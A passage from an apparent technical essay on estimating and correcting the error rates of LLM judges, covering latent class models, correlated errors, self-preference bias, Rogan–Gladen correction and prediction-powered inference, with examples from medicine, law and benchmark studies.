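Each of the eight possible patterns of verdicts has a similar formula. The task is to find the error rates and base rate that best reproduce the observed counts. Dawid and Skene alternate between estimating the labels and estimating the judges:

1. Give each item a starting probability of being positive, for example by majority vote.
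2. Estimate the base rate and each judge's error rates from those probabilities. An item with a probability of 0.8 counts as 0.8 of a positive and 0.2 of a negative.
3. Use the new error rates to recalculate each item's probability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, fitted this kind of model to chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three experienced readers recorded whether each man had pleural thickening, a scarring of the membrane around the lungs. By majority vote, 4.5% of the men had it, while the fitted model estimated the base rate at 5.4%. The last column below, calculated from the published estimates, gives the probability that a man has the condition if only that reader says yes.

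| | Men marked yes | False positive rate | False negative rate | Probability after a lone yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | 88 | 1.1% | 23.5% | 27% |
| Reader 2 | 116 | 3.5% | 35.6% | 6% |
| Reader 3 | 85 | 1.0% | 25.1% | 27% |

A majority vote would treat these lone verdicts alike, but the model gives much less weight to a yes from reader 2.

The model can also help explain a one-sided disagreement. Reader 2 said yes to 70 men whom reader 1 rejected, while reader 1 said yes to 42 whom reader 2 rejected. Reader 2's estimated false positive and false negative rates are both higher than reader 1's, which suggests more noise rather than a lower threshold. Since about 95% of the men don't have the condition, a noisier reader will produce more extra false positives than extra misses. The evidence for noise is not strong, because the estimated false negative rates have standard errors of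 11 to 17 percentage points. Walter and Irwig add that reader 2 may have used different diagnostic criteria, or that readers 1 and 3 may have made the same errors.

### Counting the unknowns

A latent class model needs at least as many free counts as unknowns. Two judges with two error rates each, plus the base rate, make five unknowns. The judges' two-by-two table has four cells, but only three are free counts because the total fixes the fourth. Many combinations of error rates and base rate therefore fit the same table exactly, and adding more items won't help to choose between them.

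| Design | Unknowns | Free counts |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges, one population | 5 | 3 |
| Two judges, two populations | 6 | 6 |
| Three judges, one population | 7 | 7 |
| Four judges, one population | 9 | 15 |

A third judge adds two unknowns but doubles the number of patterns from four to eight, which gives seven free counts, the same as the number of unknowns. The model can then usually reproduce the data exactly, whether or not its assumptions are true, so a perfect fit with three judges is not evidence that the estimates are right.

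Hui and Walter showed that two judges are enough to estimate error rates if both assess two populations with different base rates. Each judge's error rates must be the same in both populations, so the second population adds only one unknown, its base rate. They compared two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the Tine, in 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a study at a sanatorium. The estimated base rates were 2.7% in the school district and 71.7% at the sanatorium, so disagreements between the tests came mostly from false positives in the first group and false negatives in the second.

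The model estimated false negative rates of 3.4% for the Mantoux test and 3.1% for the Tine test. Among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture, the rates were 3.0% and 3.3%. The close match is reassuring, but this comparison checks only the false negative estimates. Hui and Walter consider it reasonable to assume independent errors when tests have unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but both of their own tests measure a skin reaction.

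The counts also fit a second solution in which positive and negative are swapped. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would then have 5% sensitivity and 10% specificity. To rule this out, the analyst has to assume that a judge labels positive items as positive more often than it labels negative items as positive.

For LLM judges, the two populations could be answers from a weak model and answers from a strong one. But a strong model's mistakes may be harder to spot, so the judges' error rates could differ between the populations. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* warns about this problem.

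Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, describes an application to 411 American trials for burglary or car theft in the 1950s, for which researchers had a verdict from both the trial judge and the jury. Gastwirth and Sinclair treated the two crimes as two populations and estimated that juries acquitted 19% of guilty defendants, while judges would have acquitted only 1%. They also estimated that judges would convict 0% of innocent defendants, but this estimate is almost uninformative because its standard error is 40 percentage points.

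Spencer notes that "guilty" can mean that the defendant committed the crime or that the evidence proved it to the legal standard. The calculation does not specify which meaning applies. Juries look lenient by these figures, but under the second meaning, some of their extra acquittals may have been correct.

### What counts as the truth

The two classes in a latent class model are the groups of items that best explain the verdicts, and they may not match anyone's definition of the property. Suppose 50% of items meet a strict definition of good work, another 20% meet only a broad one, and 30% meet neither. Three judges assess all the items, and each applies its own definition without error.

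| Panel | Estimated base rate | Broad definition | Strict definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two broad judges, one strict | 70% | No errors | Sensitivity of 71% |
| One broad judge, two strict | 50% | Specificity of 60% | No errors |

The model fits perfectly in both cases. With two broad judges, the positive class is the 70% of items that they pass. The strict judge passes 50 of every 70, so its sensitivity is 71%. With two strict judges, the positive class is the 50% that they pass, and the broad judge correctly rejects only 30 of every 50 negatives. Replacing one judge on the panel can therefore change the model's estimate of another judge from flawless to severe or lenient. In the Thai bar exam study, a model of this kind would probably treat the lone examiner's reading of the rules as error.

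The same percentages could come from judges that share a definition but use different thresholds, if the middle 20% of items are borderline. They could also come from two judges that miss the same faults and a third that finds them all. The model would then estimate a sensitivity of 71% for the accurate judge and no errors for the other two.

More judges help only if at least two of them use each definition. With two broad judges and two strict ones, no two-class model can reproduce the verdicts, and the poor fit is a sign that something is wrong. Adding a third class for the disputed 20% would restore the fit. With three broad judges and one strict one, a two-class model fits perfectly again.

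When quality varies by degree, items may not fall into natural classes. *AGORA* (2026) shows that the Dawid–Skene estimates then settle on the set of classes closest to the real distribution of ratings. Collecting more items makes those estimates more precise, but the classes still don't correspond to real divisions in quality.

In a survey that Spencer also discusses, Kreuter, Yan and Tourangeau asked 954 University of Maryland graduates about bad grades in three ways and compared the answers with official records. The true class was everyone who had received a D or an F.

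| Question | Bad grades not reported, by the records | Bad grades not reported, by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Ever received a D or F? | 26.2% | 2.1% |
| Ever received an unsatisfactory or failing grade? | 59.0% | 45.1% |
| What was the worst grade? | 25.0% | 1.2% |

These figures imply that about 60% of the graduates had received a D or an F, but the model's estimate was about 45%. Many people who concealed or forgot a bad grade probably did so on more than one question. The model's positive class seems to have been graduates who acknowledged a bad grade rather than those who had received one. The middle question is also worded more narrowly, because some people may not regard a D as unsatisfactory or failing. That difference in meaning appears in the model as a high error rate.

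Spencer builds on a result that Uebersax published in 1988. If the judges identify the model's classes better than chance, and the true label adds no information about their verdicts once the class is known, the model's estimate of each error rate is either correct or too low. In effect, the model's classes are the ones that make the judges look most accurate.

### How shared errors distort the estimates

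Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, derived formulas that show where the estimates for three judges come from. Let p(A) be judge A's yes rate, and let cov(A,B) be the share of items that both A and B mark yes, minus the share expected if their verdicts were unrelated. Judge A's estimated sensitivity is

Se(A) = p(A) + √( [cov(A,B) · cov(A,C) / cov(B,C)] · (1 − π)/π )

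A judge that can't tell positives from negatives would answer yes to positives at its overall yes rate, so the formula starts from that rate and adds a term that increases with the judge's agreement with the others. If A and B make the same mistakes, cov(A,B) rises, which increases the term for both. C's term decreases because cov(A,B) is in its denominator.

For example, suppose three judges each label 80% of positives and 80% of negatives correctly, and half the items are positive. Judges A and B are both wrong on 14% of the items in each class, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. Judge C's errors are independent of theirs. The model estimates a sensitivity and specificity of 94% for A and B, but only 71% for C. It fits the counts exactly, so nothing in the counts shows that the three judges are equally accurate.

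Pepe and Janes also applied the model to three hearing tests on 666 subjects whose true hearing status was known.

| | Sensitivity: model | Sensitivity: actual | Specificity: model | Specificity: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 84% | 66% | 87% | 60% |
| Test 2 | 76% | 63% | 87% | 64% |
| Test 3 | 90% | 75% | 69% | 46% |

All six estimates are too high, by 14 to 27 percentage points. The true labels confirm that the tests' errors were correlated, which no one could have detected from the three tests' results alone. The model's probabilities for individual subjects were also wrong, most of all for those who were positive on tests 1 and 3 but negative on test 2. It gave them an 86% probability of hearing impairment, but only 37% had it. When all three tests were positive, it gave a probability of 99%, but only 63% of those subjects were impaired. When all three were negative, it gave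 a probability of about 1%, but 23% were impaired.

The same weakness affects attempts to find unreliable verdicts from disagreement alone. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) tests several scores for ranking LLM verdicts by their risk of error, including one from the Dawid–Skene model. Another score measures how evenly the votes divide, so a unanimous panel gets zero whether its verdict is right or wrong.

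### Do LLM judges err independently?

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, note that LLM judges can make the same mistakes because of shared training text, benchmarks, synthetic data and alignment methods. They therefore don't assume that the judges' errors are independent. They find that, without this assumption or other information, a panel's verdicts can't narrow down the base rate at all. The verdicts could follow the same pattern on positive items as on negative ones, in which case any base rate from 0% to 100% would fit the data.

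It doesn't help to assume that positive items receive at least as many yes verdicts as negative ones, because the numbers could still be equal. Independent evidence about the judges' accuracy can narrow the range. The three economists also recommend recording which judge gave each verdict, not just the vote count, since two votes from reliable judges are stronger evidence than two from unreliable ones.

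Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured how strongly errors correlate within juries formed by running one model several times. They used LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately difficult choices between two answers. The correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models. At a correlation of 0.95, five votes carry about as much information as 1.04 independent votes, and at 0.69 they carry about as much as 1.3. Increasing a Qwen3-1.7B jury from one run to five raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

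Even the MiniMax correlations are higher than the 0.63 between judges A and B in the example above. Repeated runs of one model are an extreme case, but juries of different models also performed worse than they would have if their errors were independent. Yang and colleagues conclude that mixing model families doesn't by itself make errors independent.

Their main evidence comes from choices between two answers. For pass-or-fail verdicts, the best evidence comes from the programming study by Jain and colleagues, in which all fourteen judges passed much of the same invalid feedback. A latent class model fitted to those verdicts would be unlikely to classify that feedback as invalid.

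Analysts can also fit a latent class model to repeated verdicts from a single LLM. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) uses a version that allows those verdicts to be correlated. In one test, the smallest LLM accepted 87.8% of the positive items and 78.6% of the negative ones. Taking the majority vote of five independent runs would increase the share of negatives accepted to about 93%. The latent class model can represent this leniency because it requires only that the LLM accept positives more often than negatives. But if the LLM accepts a negative item on every run, its verdicts don't distinguish that item from a positive one.

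### Allowing for dependence

Supporters of latent class models reply that it is sometimes reasonable to assume that errors are independent. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* makes this case for tests of a gene variant. Earlier work by the same researchers had found no evidence of correlated errors between laboratories that used the same method, and they considered such errors even less likely between different methods. They accept that positive correlations would make the tests look more accurate than they are. Their setting is unusually favourable, because whether a woman carries a gene variant doesn't depend on how anyone interprets a rubric.

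With four or more judges, the spare counts allow a test of whether the model fits. A poor fit is a useful warning of correlated errors, although Walter and Irwig point out that it can have other causes. A good fit is less informative because the test may have little power. The example with three broad judges and one strict one would pass the test no matter how many items the judges assessed.

Other models include the dependence directly, some by adding a correlation between particular pairs of judges and others by giving each item its own difficulty, so that all the judges are more likely to err on hard items. Nakamura and colleagues' study offers some support for the second approach, because the LLMs disagreed most about the texts that also divided people. But if those texts are ambiguous, as Nakamura and colleagues argue, it would be a mistake to treat them as difficult items with one true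 label.

To choose between these models, analysts need to know which judges share errors. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, a 2024 simulation study, recommends deciding this in advance, based on how the tests work. For LLM judges, a common developer or base model is a clue, but the results from mixed juries suggest it isn't enough.

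It is hard to tell from the data which form of dependence is right. *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (Albert and Dodd, 2004) examined models that make different assumptions about dependence. According to a summary from NIH, the US medical research agency, the estimated error rates depended on those assumptions, yet it was hard to tell the models apart using the data. *Latent Class Analysis*, a review of tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports that telling such models apart is typically very difficult with ten or fewer tests, and few evaluations use more than ten judges.

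In their 2005 working paper, Pepe and Janes cautioned strongly against latent class analysis with only three tests. The published version, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), is milder and calls for careful justification of any assumption about dependence, based partly on a clear clinical definition of the disease. The equivalent for LLM judges would be a rubric that settles the disputed cases before anyone fits a model.

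A small number of trusted labels can improve the estimates more than a more elaborate model can. In a follow-up study that the NIH summary also describes, Albert and Dodd assumed that the true label was available for a fraction of the items. Even a small percentage of true labels made the estimated error rates insensitive to the assumed form of dependence. If the people who provide those labels don't apply the intended definition, the model will again count correct verdicts as errors.

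## What one-sided error does to comparisons, and how to correct it

A judge that passes too much bad work raises the scores of all the systems it marks. How this affects the comparison between them depends on whether its error rates are the same for each system. Epidemiologists have studied this problem since at least 1954, when the biostatistician Irwin Bross analysed errors in two-by-two tables. They call misclassification *nondifferential* when the error rates are the same across groups, and *differential* when they differ. According to the European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies*, nondifferential errors usually make an effect look smaller than it is. Copeland and colleagues showed in 1977 that differential errors can bias a comparison in either direction.

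### Equal error rates shrink a difference

Let π be the base rate, here the share of a system's answers that deserve to pass, and let J be Youden's index, Se + Sp − 1. The earlier formula for a judge's yes rate then simplifies to

J · π + (1 − Sp)

The last term is the same for every system, so it cancels when we subtract one system's pass rate from another's. The observed difference is therefore J times the true difference.

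Suppose two systems have true pass rates of 70% and 60%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 25%, roughly like the judges of programming feedback. J is then 0.21. The judge passes 89.7% of the first system's answers and 87.6% of the second's, so the ten-point difference shrinks to 2.1 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level, we would need about 350 answers from each system if people graded them without error, and about 3,600 if this judge graded them.

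The ranking stays correct on average as long as J is positive, which helps explain why even crude judges ranked the nine quiz models well. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* describes the same shrinkage in clinical trials that classify each patient as a responder or non-responder, provided the errors are independent of other errors in the data. The shrinkage applies to the average result, so a single small sample can still exaggerate a difference.

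A judge that never passes bad work but fails some good work multiplies every pass rate by its sensitivity. This shrinks the difference between two systems' pass rates but leaves their ratio unchanged. Simulations in *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* show a similar result for odds ratios. With perfect specificity and equal sensitivity in both groups, the typical estimate was within about 3% of the true value. With a specificity of 99%, the vaccine always looked noticeably less effective than it was.

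### Unequal error rates can reverse a ranking

Now suppose the judge's specificity falls to 10% for the weaker system only. That system's observed pass rate rises to 93.6%, while the stronger one stays at 89.7%, so the ranking reverses. For systems 1 and 2, the observed difference is

J₁ · (π₁ − π₂) + π₂ · (Se₁ − Se₂) + (1 − π₂) · (Sp₂ − Sp₁)

The first term is the true difference after shrinkage, which is +2.1 points here. The other two terms come entirely from the judge's unequal errors. Sensitivity is the same for both systems, but the difference in specificity contributes −6.0 points, which brings the measured difference to −3.9. Because the judge shrinks the true difference so much, a much smaller gap in specificity would also reverse the ranking. The reversal happens once the judge's specificity for the weaker system drops below about 20%.

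In the vaccine simulations, a test that detected 97.5% of infections in vaccinated people but 92.5% in unvaccinated people made the vaccine look less effective than it was. When the two rates were swapped and the test gave no false positives, the vaccine looked more effective than it was.

### Whether LLM judges make different errors for different systems

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured judges' error rates separately for each model they judged. Two LLM judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to multiple-choice questions in four subjects. In four of the eight combinations of judge and subject, the judge's sensitivity or specificity clearly differed between the two models being judged.

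The gap was largest in biology, where Mistral Large passed 98.8% of Qwen's right answers but 74.6% of Gemma 3's. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen on the test questions, yet Mistral Large scored it 12.7 points lower. The Gemma judge also scored Gemma lower than Qwen, by 11.5 points, so the error can't be a preference for the judge's own model family.

The disagreement may come from a difference in definition. The judges saw each system's reasoning without its final answer, and had to decide whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient to reach the right answer. The reference label recorded only whether the final answer was right. If Gemma 3 often reached the right answer with incomplete reasoning, the judges were following their instructions when they rejected that reasoning.

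Favouritism is a better-known cause of unequal errors. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) reported that LLMs rate their own writing above other text that people consider equally good, and that models better at recognising their own writing favour it more strongly. But a judge may rate its own answers highly because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares the judge's scores for its own answers with separate "gold" judgements of their quality, and *Play Favorites* (2025) uses a statistical model to distinguish quality from bias. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) uses questions with checkable answers. It found that much of the self-preference was deserved, and that the undeserved part persisted particularly on questions the judge itself answered badly.

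A judge that can't solve a question may accept a wrong answer to it from anyone. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* They took cases where a judge had to choose between its own worse answer and another model's better one, and replaced the judge's answer with an equally unsuccessful answer from a third model. On average, this control accounted for about 90% of the self-preference that earlier methods measured.

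Individual judges differ widely from the average. On the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 62.0% chance of winning, 19.3 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers, though these figures come from only 50 questions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 35.5% and 0.3 points. Some judges were less likely to choose their own wrong answer than another model's.

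This control matters more for explaining the bias than for correcting scores. A judge's own wrong answers are all on questions it got wrong, while another model's wrong answers include some on questions the judge can solve, where it should catch more mistakes. Its specificity can therefore be lower for its own answers even if it has no preference for them.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied yes-or-no verdicts, so their results are easier to apply here. They measured how often a judge passed a requirement that the answer had failed, then divided that rate for the judge's own answers by the rate for unrelated models' answers. A program could check every requirement, so the reference labels didn't depend on personal opinion.

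On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, GPT-5's ratio was 20, Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 1.8 and Qwen 3 235B's was 0.8. GPT-5's ratio was so high partly because it rarely passed other models' failures. Since no rate can exceed 100%, a ratio of 20 means it passed at most about 5% of them. On IFEval, which tests simple instructions such as "no commas", eleven of the twelve judges had ratios above 1, but only two of the differences were statistically significant.

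Pombal and colleagues also grouped problems by the judges' average accuracy to check whether stronger models' mistakes are simply harder to detect. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups, but GPT-oss-120B's fell from 6.0 overall to 1.1 on the hardest problems. The check doesn't rule out the possibility that a model writes a faulty program because it misreads the task, then misreads it again as the judge.

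Errors like these can change a published score. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, GPT-5 rated itself 4.6 points too high on a 100-point scale, and Gemma 3 4B rated itself 10.9 points too high. These figures exclude each judge's general leniency, but they were measured against a majority vote of five LLMs, with no human labels. Both Llama judges were less likely to overrate their own answers than those of unrelated models.

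Judges can also prefer answers from models made by their own developer. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four model families compare answers from every pair of those families. How much more often a judge chose its own family than the other families, the obvious measure of bias, closely tracked the quality of the family's answers (correlation 0.95). By this measure, Qwen, the strongest family, looked very biased and Yi, the weakest, looked unbiased.

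Awuni and colleagues then compared different judges' support for the same family's answers. Each of the four families received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from its own judge, including 7.6 points for both Yi and Qwen. Accounting for human preferences on a subset of the items barely changed the estimate, although the two human labelers agreed only moderately (kappa 0.48). Text from a judge's own family was also more predictable to that judge, and adjusting for this reduced the effect by 61%. The judges chose between two answers, so the study can't show how sensitivity and specificity differ in pass-or-fail marking.

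Removing authors' names prevents only one form of favouritism. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had judges score selections. These carry less of a model's writing style than ordinary answers do. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know the source. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score and labelling it as another's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. In ordinary answers, familiar wording could still affect an anonymous comparison.

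### Recovering the true pass rate

If we know a judge's sensitivity and specificity, we can work backwards from its pass rate p. The Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for medical screening, rearranges the earlier formula:

π = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

For the stronger system in the example, this gives (0.897 + 0.25 − 1)/0.21, or 70%. But dividing by 0.21 also magnifies chance variation, multiplying the sampling variance of the raw rate by 1/0.21², or about 23. With 1,000 answers, the standard error rises from 1.0 percentage point to 4.6, even if we know the error rates exactly.

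We normally have to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from answers that people have also labelled, which adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues provide a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty from both the labelled and unlabelled answers. They tested it in simulations with 1,000 unlabelled answers, 200 labelled ones and a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. Their interval contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. An interval around the raw score almost never did, except when the true accuracy was close to the level at which the judge's errors cancel.

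Anyone with 200 human labels could also ignore the judge and report the share of those answers that people passed. For a judge that has equal sensitivity and specificity and marks a very large number of answers, Lee and colleagues' formula implies that correction beats this approach only if both rates are above a threshold. The threshold is about 85% when the true pass rate is 50%, and about 93% when it is 90%. Lee and colleagues found that none of the judges they evaluated on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was accurate enough yet.

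### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the same two sets of answers differently. It measures how far the judge's pass rate exceeds the human pass rate on the labelled answers, then subtracts that excess from the judge's pass rate on the unlabelled ones. A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much weight the judge receives:

estimate = π(labelled) + λ · [p(unlabelled) − p(labelled)]

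Ordinary PPI sets λ to 1, and setting λ to 0 gives an estimate that uses only the human labels. PPI++ chooses the λ that gives the estimate the smallest variance.

The table compares the methods for a system with a true pass rate of 70%. People label 200 randomly chosen answers, and the judge also marks 1,000 others. The figures are approximate standard errors in percentage points.

| Method | Judge with 96% sensitivity, 25% specificity | Judge with 95% sensitivity and specificity |
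|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw pass rate | 1.0, but 19.7 points too high | 1.5, but 2.0 points too low |
| Human labels only | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 10.7 | 2.4 |
| PPI | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| PPI++ | 3.1 | 1.9 |

With the lenient judge, Rogan–Gladen is much worse than using the human labels alone, and even PPI++ gains almost nothing from 1,000 extra verdicts. All three corrections help with the accurate judge.

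Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples, unless the judge is perfect. The proof assumes that people label a random sample of the answers under evaluation. On Chatbot Arena data with a tenth of the comparisons labelled (41 to 49 labels), the average 90% interval was 0.27 to 0.30 wide for PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan–Gladen. However, a simple interval based on the human labels alone would have been about 0.23 to 0.26 wide, so the judges seem to have added little or no precision.

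Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen because labelled answers often come from an older or specially constructed set with a different pass rate. Suppose only half the labelled answers deserve to pass. The lenient judge would pass 85.5% of them, an excess of 35.5 points. PPI subtracts that excess from the judge's 89.7% pass rate for the stronger system and gives 54.2%, far below the true 70%. Rogan–Gladen still gives 70%, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets.

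The two sides mostly describe different situations. PPI is the better choice when there is a fresh random sample from each system, and it works even if the judge's errors depend on length, style or author. When the labels are old and the pass rate is different, ordinary PPI is biased, and Rogan–Gladen is accurate only if the error rates have stayed the same. Chen and colleagues leave changes in the pass rate to future work.

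PPI also depends on how people choose which answers to label. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most applications to AI evaluation assume that the choice doesn't depend on earlier results, although newer versions of PPI relax this assumption. Labels collected only where two judges disagree would not be a suitable sample for the basic method.

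### Reusing one system's error rates for another

Estimating a judge's error rates once and reusing them avoids labelling a new sample for every system, but the correction can make a comparison worse if the rates differ between systems. In the example with the reversed ranking, the judge's specificity was 25% for the stronger system and 10% for the weaker one. If we correct both scores using 25%, the weaker system's estimate is 88.6% and its false lead grows from 3.9 points to 18.6.

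Fiedler found the same problem in real data. The table shows Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen 2.5's in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
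| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

Correcting with shared error rates roughly doubled the raw error in mathematics and more than doubled it in biology. Separate rates removed most of this bias, but Rogan–Gladen's interval for biology was too wide to be useful. PPI++ did best overall, although its biology interval missed the true difference. An unrepresentative labelled set may be the reason, because Fiedler used only one random division into labelled and test questions, and PPI++ relies mainly on the labelled answers when the judge is poor.

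Switching to PPI++ doesn't avoid the problem if the systems share labels. Fiedler shows that PPI++ must then use a λ of 1/J to be unbiased, which makes it identical to Rogan–Gladen.

Fiedler recommends checking whether J differs between systems before applying the same error rates to all of them. That check can miss favouritism. Suppose a judge has 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity for most systems, but 85% and 75% for its own answers. J is 0.6 in both cases, yet using the general rates to correct the score the judge gives itself would leave that score 8.3 points too high. A judge that applies a lower passing threshold to one system produces this pattern, so sensitivity and specificity need separate checks.

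Lee and colleagues suggest estimating error rates separately for groups of answers, such as short and long ones, when the judge's errors depend on a feature like length. This helps if the systems differ only in that feature.

### Correcting a panel of judges

Jain and colleagues tried two ways to correct for the leniency of the fourteen judges of programming feedback. One was a minority veto, which rejects feedback if at least four of the fourteen judges call it invalid. After repairs to missing and badly formatted verdicts, its estimate of the share of valid feedback was off by at most 2.8 percentage points for the six systems with human labels. The largest error was 4.8 points for a simple majority vote and 17.6 for the worst single judge. The researchers used the human labels to choose the threshold of four, so the veto would probably do somewhat worse on new systems.

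The veto is still lenient, with a sensitivity of 95.5% and a specificity of 30.9%. Its estimates are close mainly because its two kinds of error cancel when about 94% of the feedback is valid. For five of the six systems, the true share was between 92.8% and 95.4%. If only half of a system's feedback were valid, the estimated share from a veto with the same error rates would be 82%.

The other method is a regression that applies the formula for a judge's pass rate to all fourteen systems and all fourteen judges at once. It uses the 196 pass rates to estimate 42 quantities, which are the quality of each system and the sensitivity and specificity of each judge. Human labels for some systems constrain the estimates. Without labels, the average maximum error was 15.8 points. With one labelled system, the regression did about as well as the best veto, and with five the error fell to 1.2 points.

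The regression's 1.2 points isn't directly comparable with the veto's 2.8. With five of the six systems labelled, only one remains for testing, so 1.2 is the average of six single errors, while 2.8 is the largest of six. Ignoring the judges and guessing that each system matches the average of the other five would be wrong by about 2.3 points on average. The regression improves on that, but labelling five systems for this study took the team about 200 hours of human work.

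The regression assumes that each judge's error rates are the same for every system, which Jain and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption. Their figures are a reason to doubt it. GPT-4's feedback was valid 86.5% of the time, and a veto with the average error rates would have put that at 91.9%, which is 5.4 points too high. The actual error was at most 2.8 points. Unless the published figures come from different versions of the data, the panel must have been stricter with GPT-4's feedback than with the other systems' feedback.

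### Correction when the judges use different definitions

A correction converts a judge's pass rate into an estimate of the pass rate the reference labels would give. If the judge and the reference use different definitions, the corrected rate reflects the reference's definition instead of the judge's.

In the earlier example, judge A passed every correct answer (62.1%) and judge B passed only those that also cited a source (37.9%). The Rogan–Gladen correction changes A's rate to 37.9% if the reference labels require a source, and B's rate to 62.1% if they require only correctness. Both calculations are right, but neither shows whether answers should have to cite a source.

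Error rates that come from a difference in definition are especially risky to reuse on another system, because they depend on the kind of work a system produces. Suppose a second system gets 620 of 1,000 answers right but cites a source in only 100 of those. Judge A passes 62.0%, and correcting with the first system's error rates gives 37.7%, but only 10% meet the stricter definition. Judge A hasn't changed, but its specificity against the stricter labels has fallen from 61% to 42%. The same problem could arise in Young's study, where the choice of judge changed the ranking, if the models acknowledge hints in different ways.

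### When to correct, rewrite the rubric or report both rates

Correction makes sense when everyone agrees on the definition, trusted labels follow it, and the aim is to estimate a rate. It can't identify which individual answers the judge wrongly passed. A team that uses verdicts to filter training data or approve code needs a stricter threshold, a better judge or human review.

Each system in a comparison needs its own labelled sample, preferably chosen at random. Fiedler recommends reporting both error rates with confidence intervals, and making a weaker claim when the judge is poor instead of choosing the most favourable estimate. If the judge adds almost nothing to the human labels, it is simplest to report the human result.

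If a blind review of the disputed items shows that the judges disagree about a rule the rubric leaves open, the rubric needs rewriting. Someone has to decide, for example, whether a correct answer without a source should pass. The judges then have to mark the items again, and people have to check any reference labels that the new rule affects. Error rates measured under the old rubric no longer apply.

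Sometimes both definitions are useful, as with mentioning a hint and depending on it. In that case, or when there are no trusted labels to correct towards, it is better to report both rates on the same items, with the definition behind each and the counts b and c. If one system leads under both judges, the ranking doesn't depend on which of them is used, although a bias the judges share could still affect it. If the leader changes between judges, a single corrected score would hide that the winner depends on the definition or the judge.
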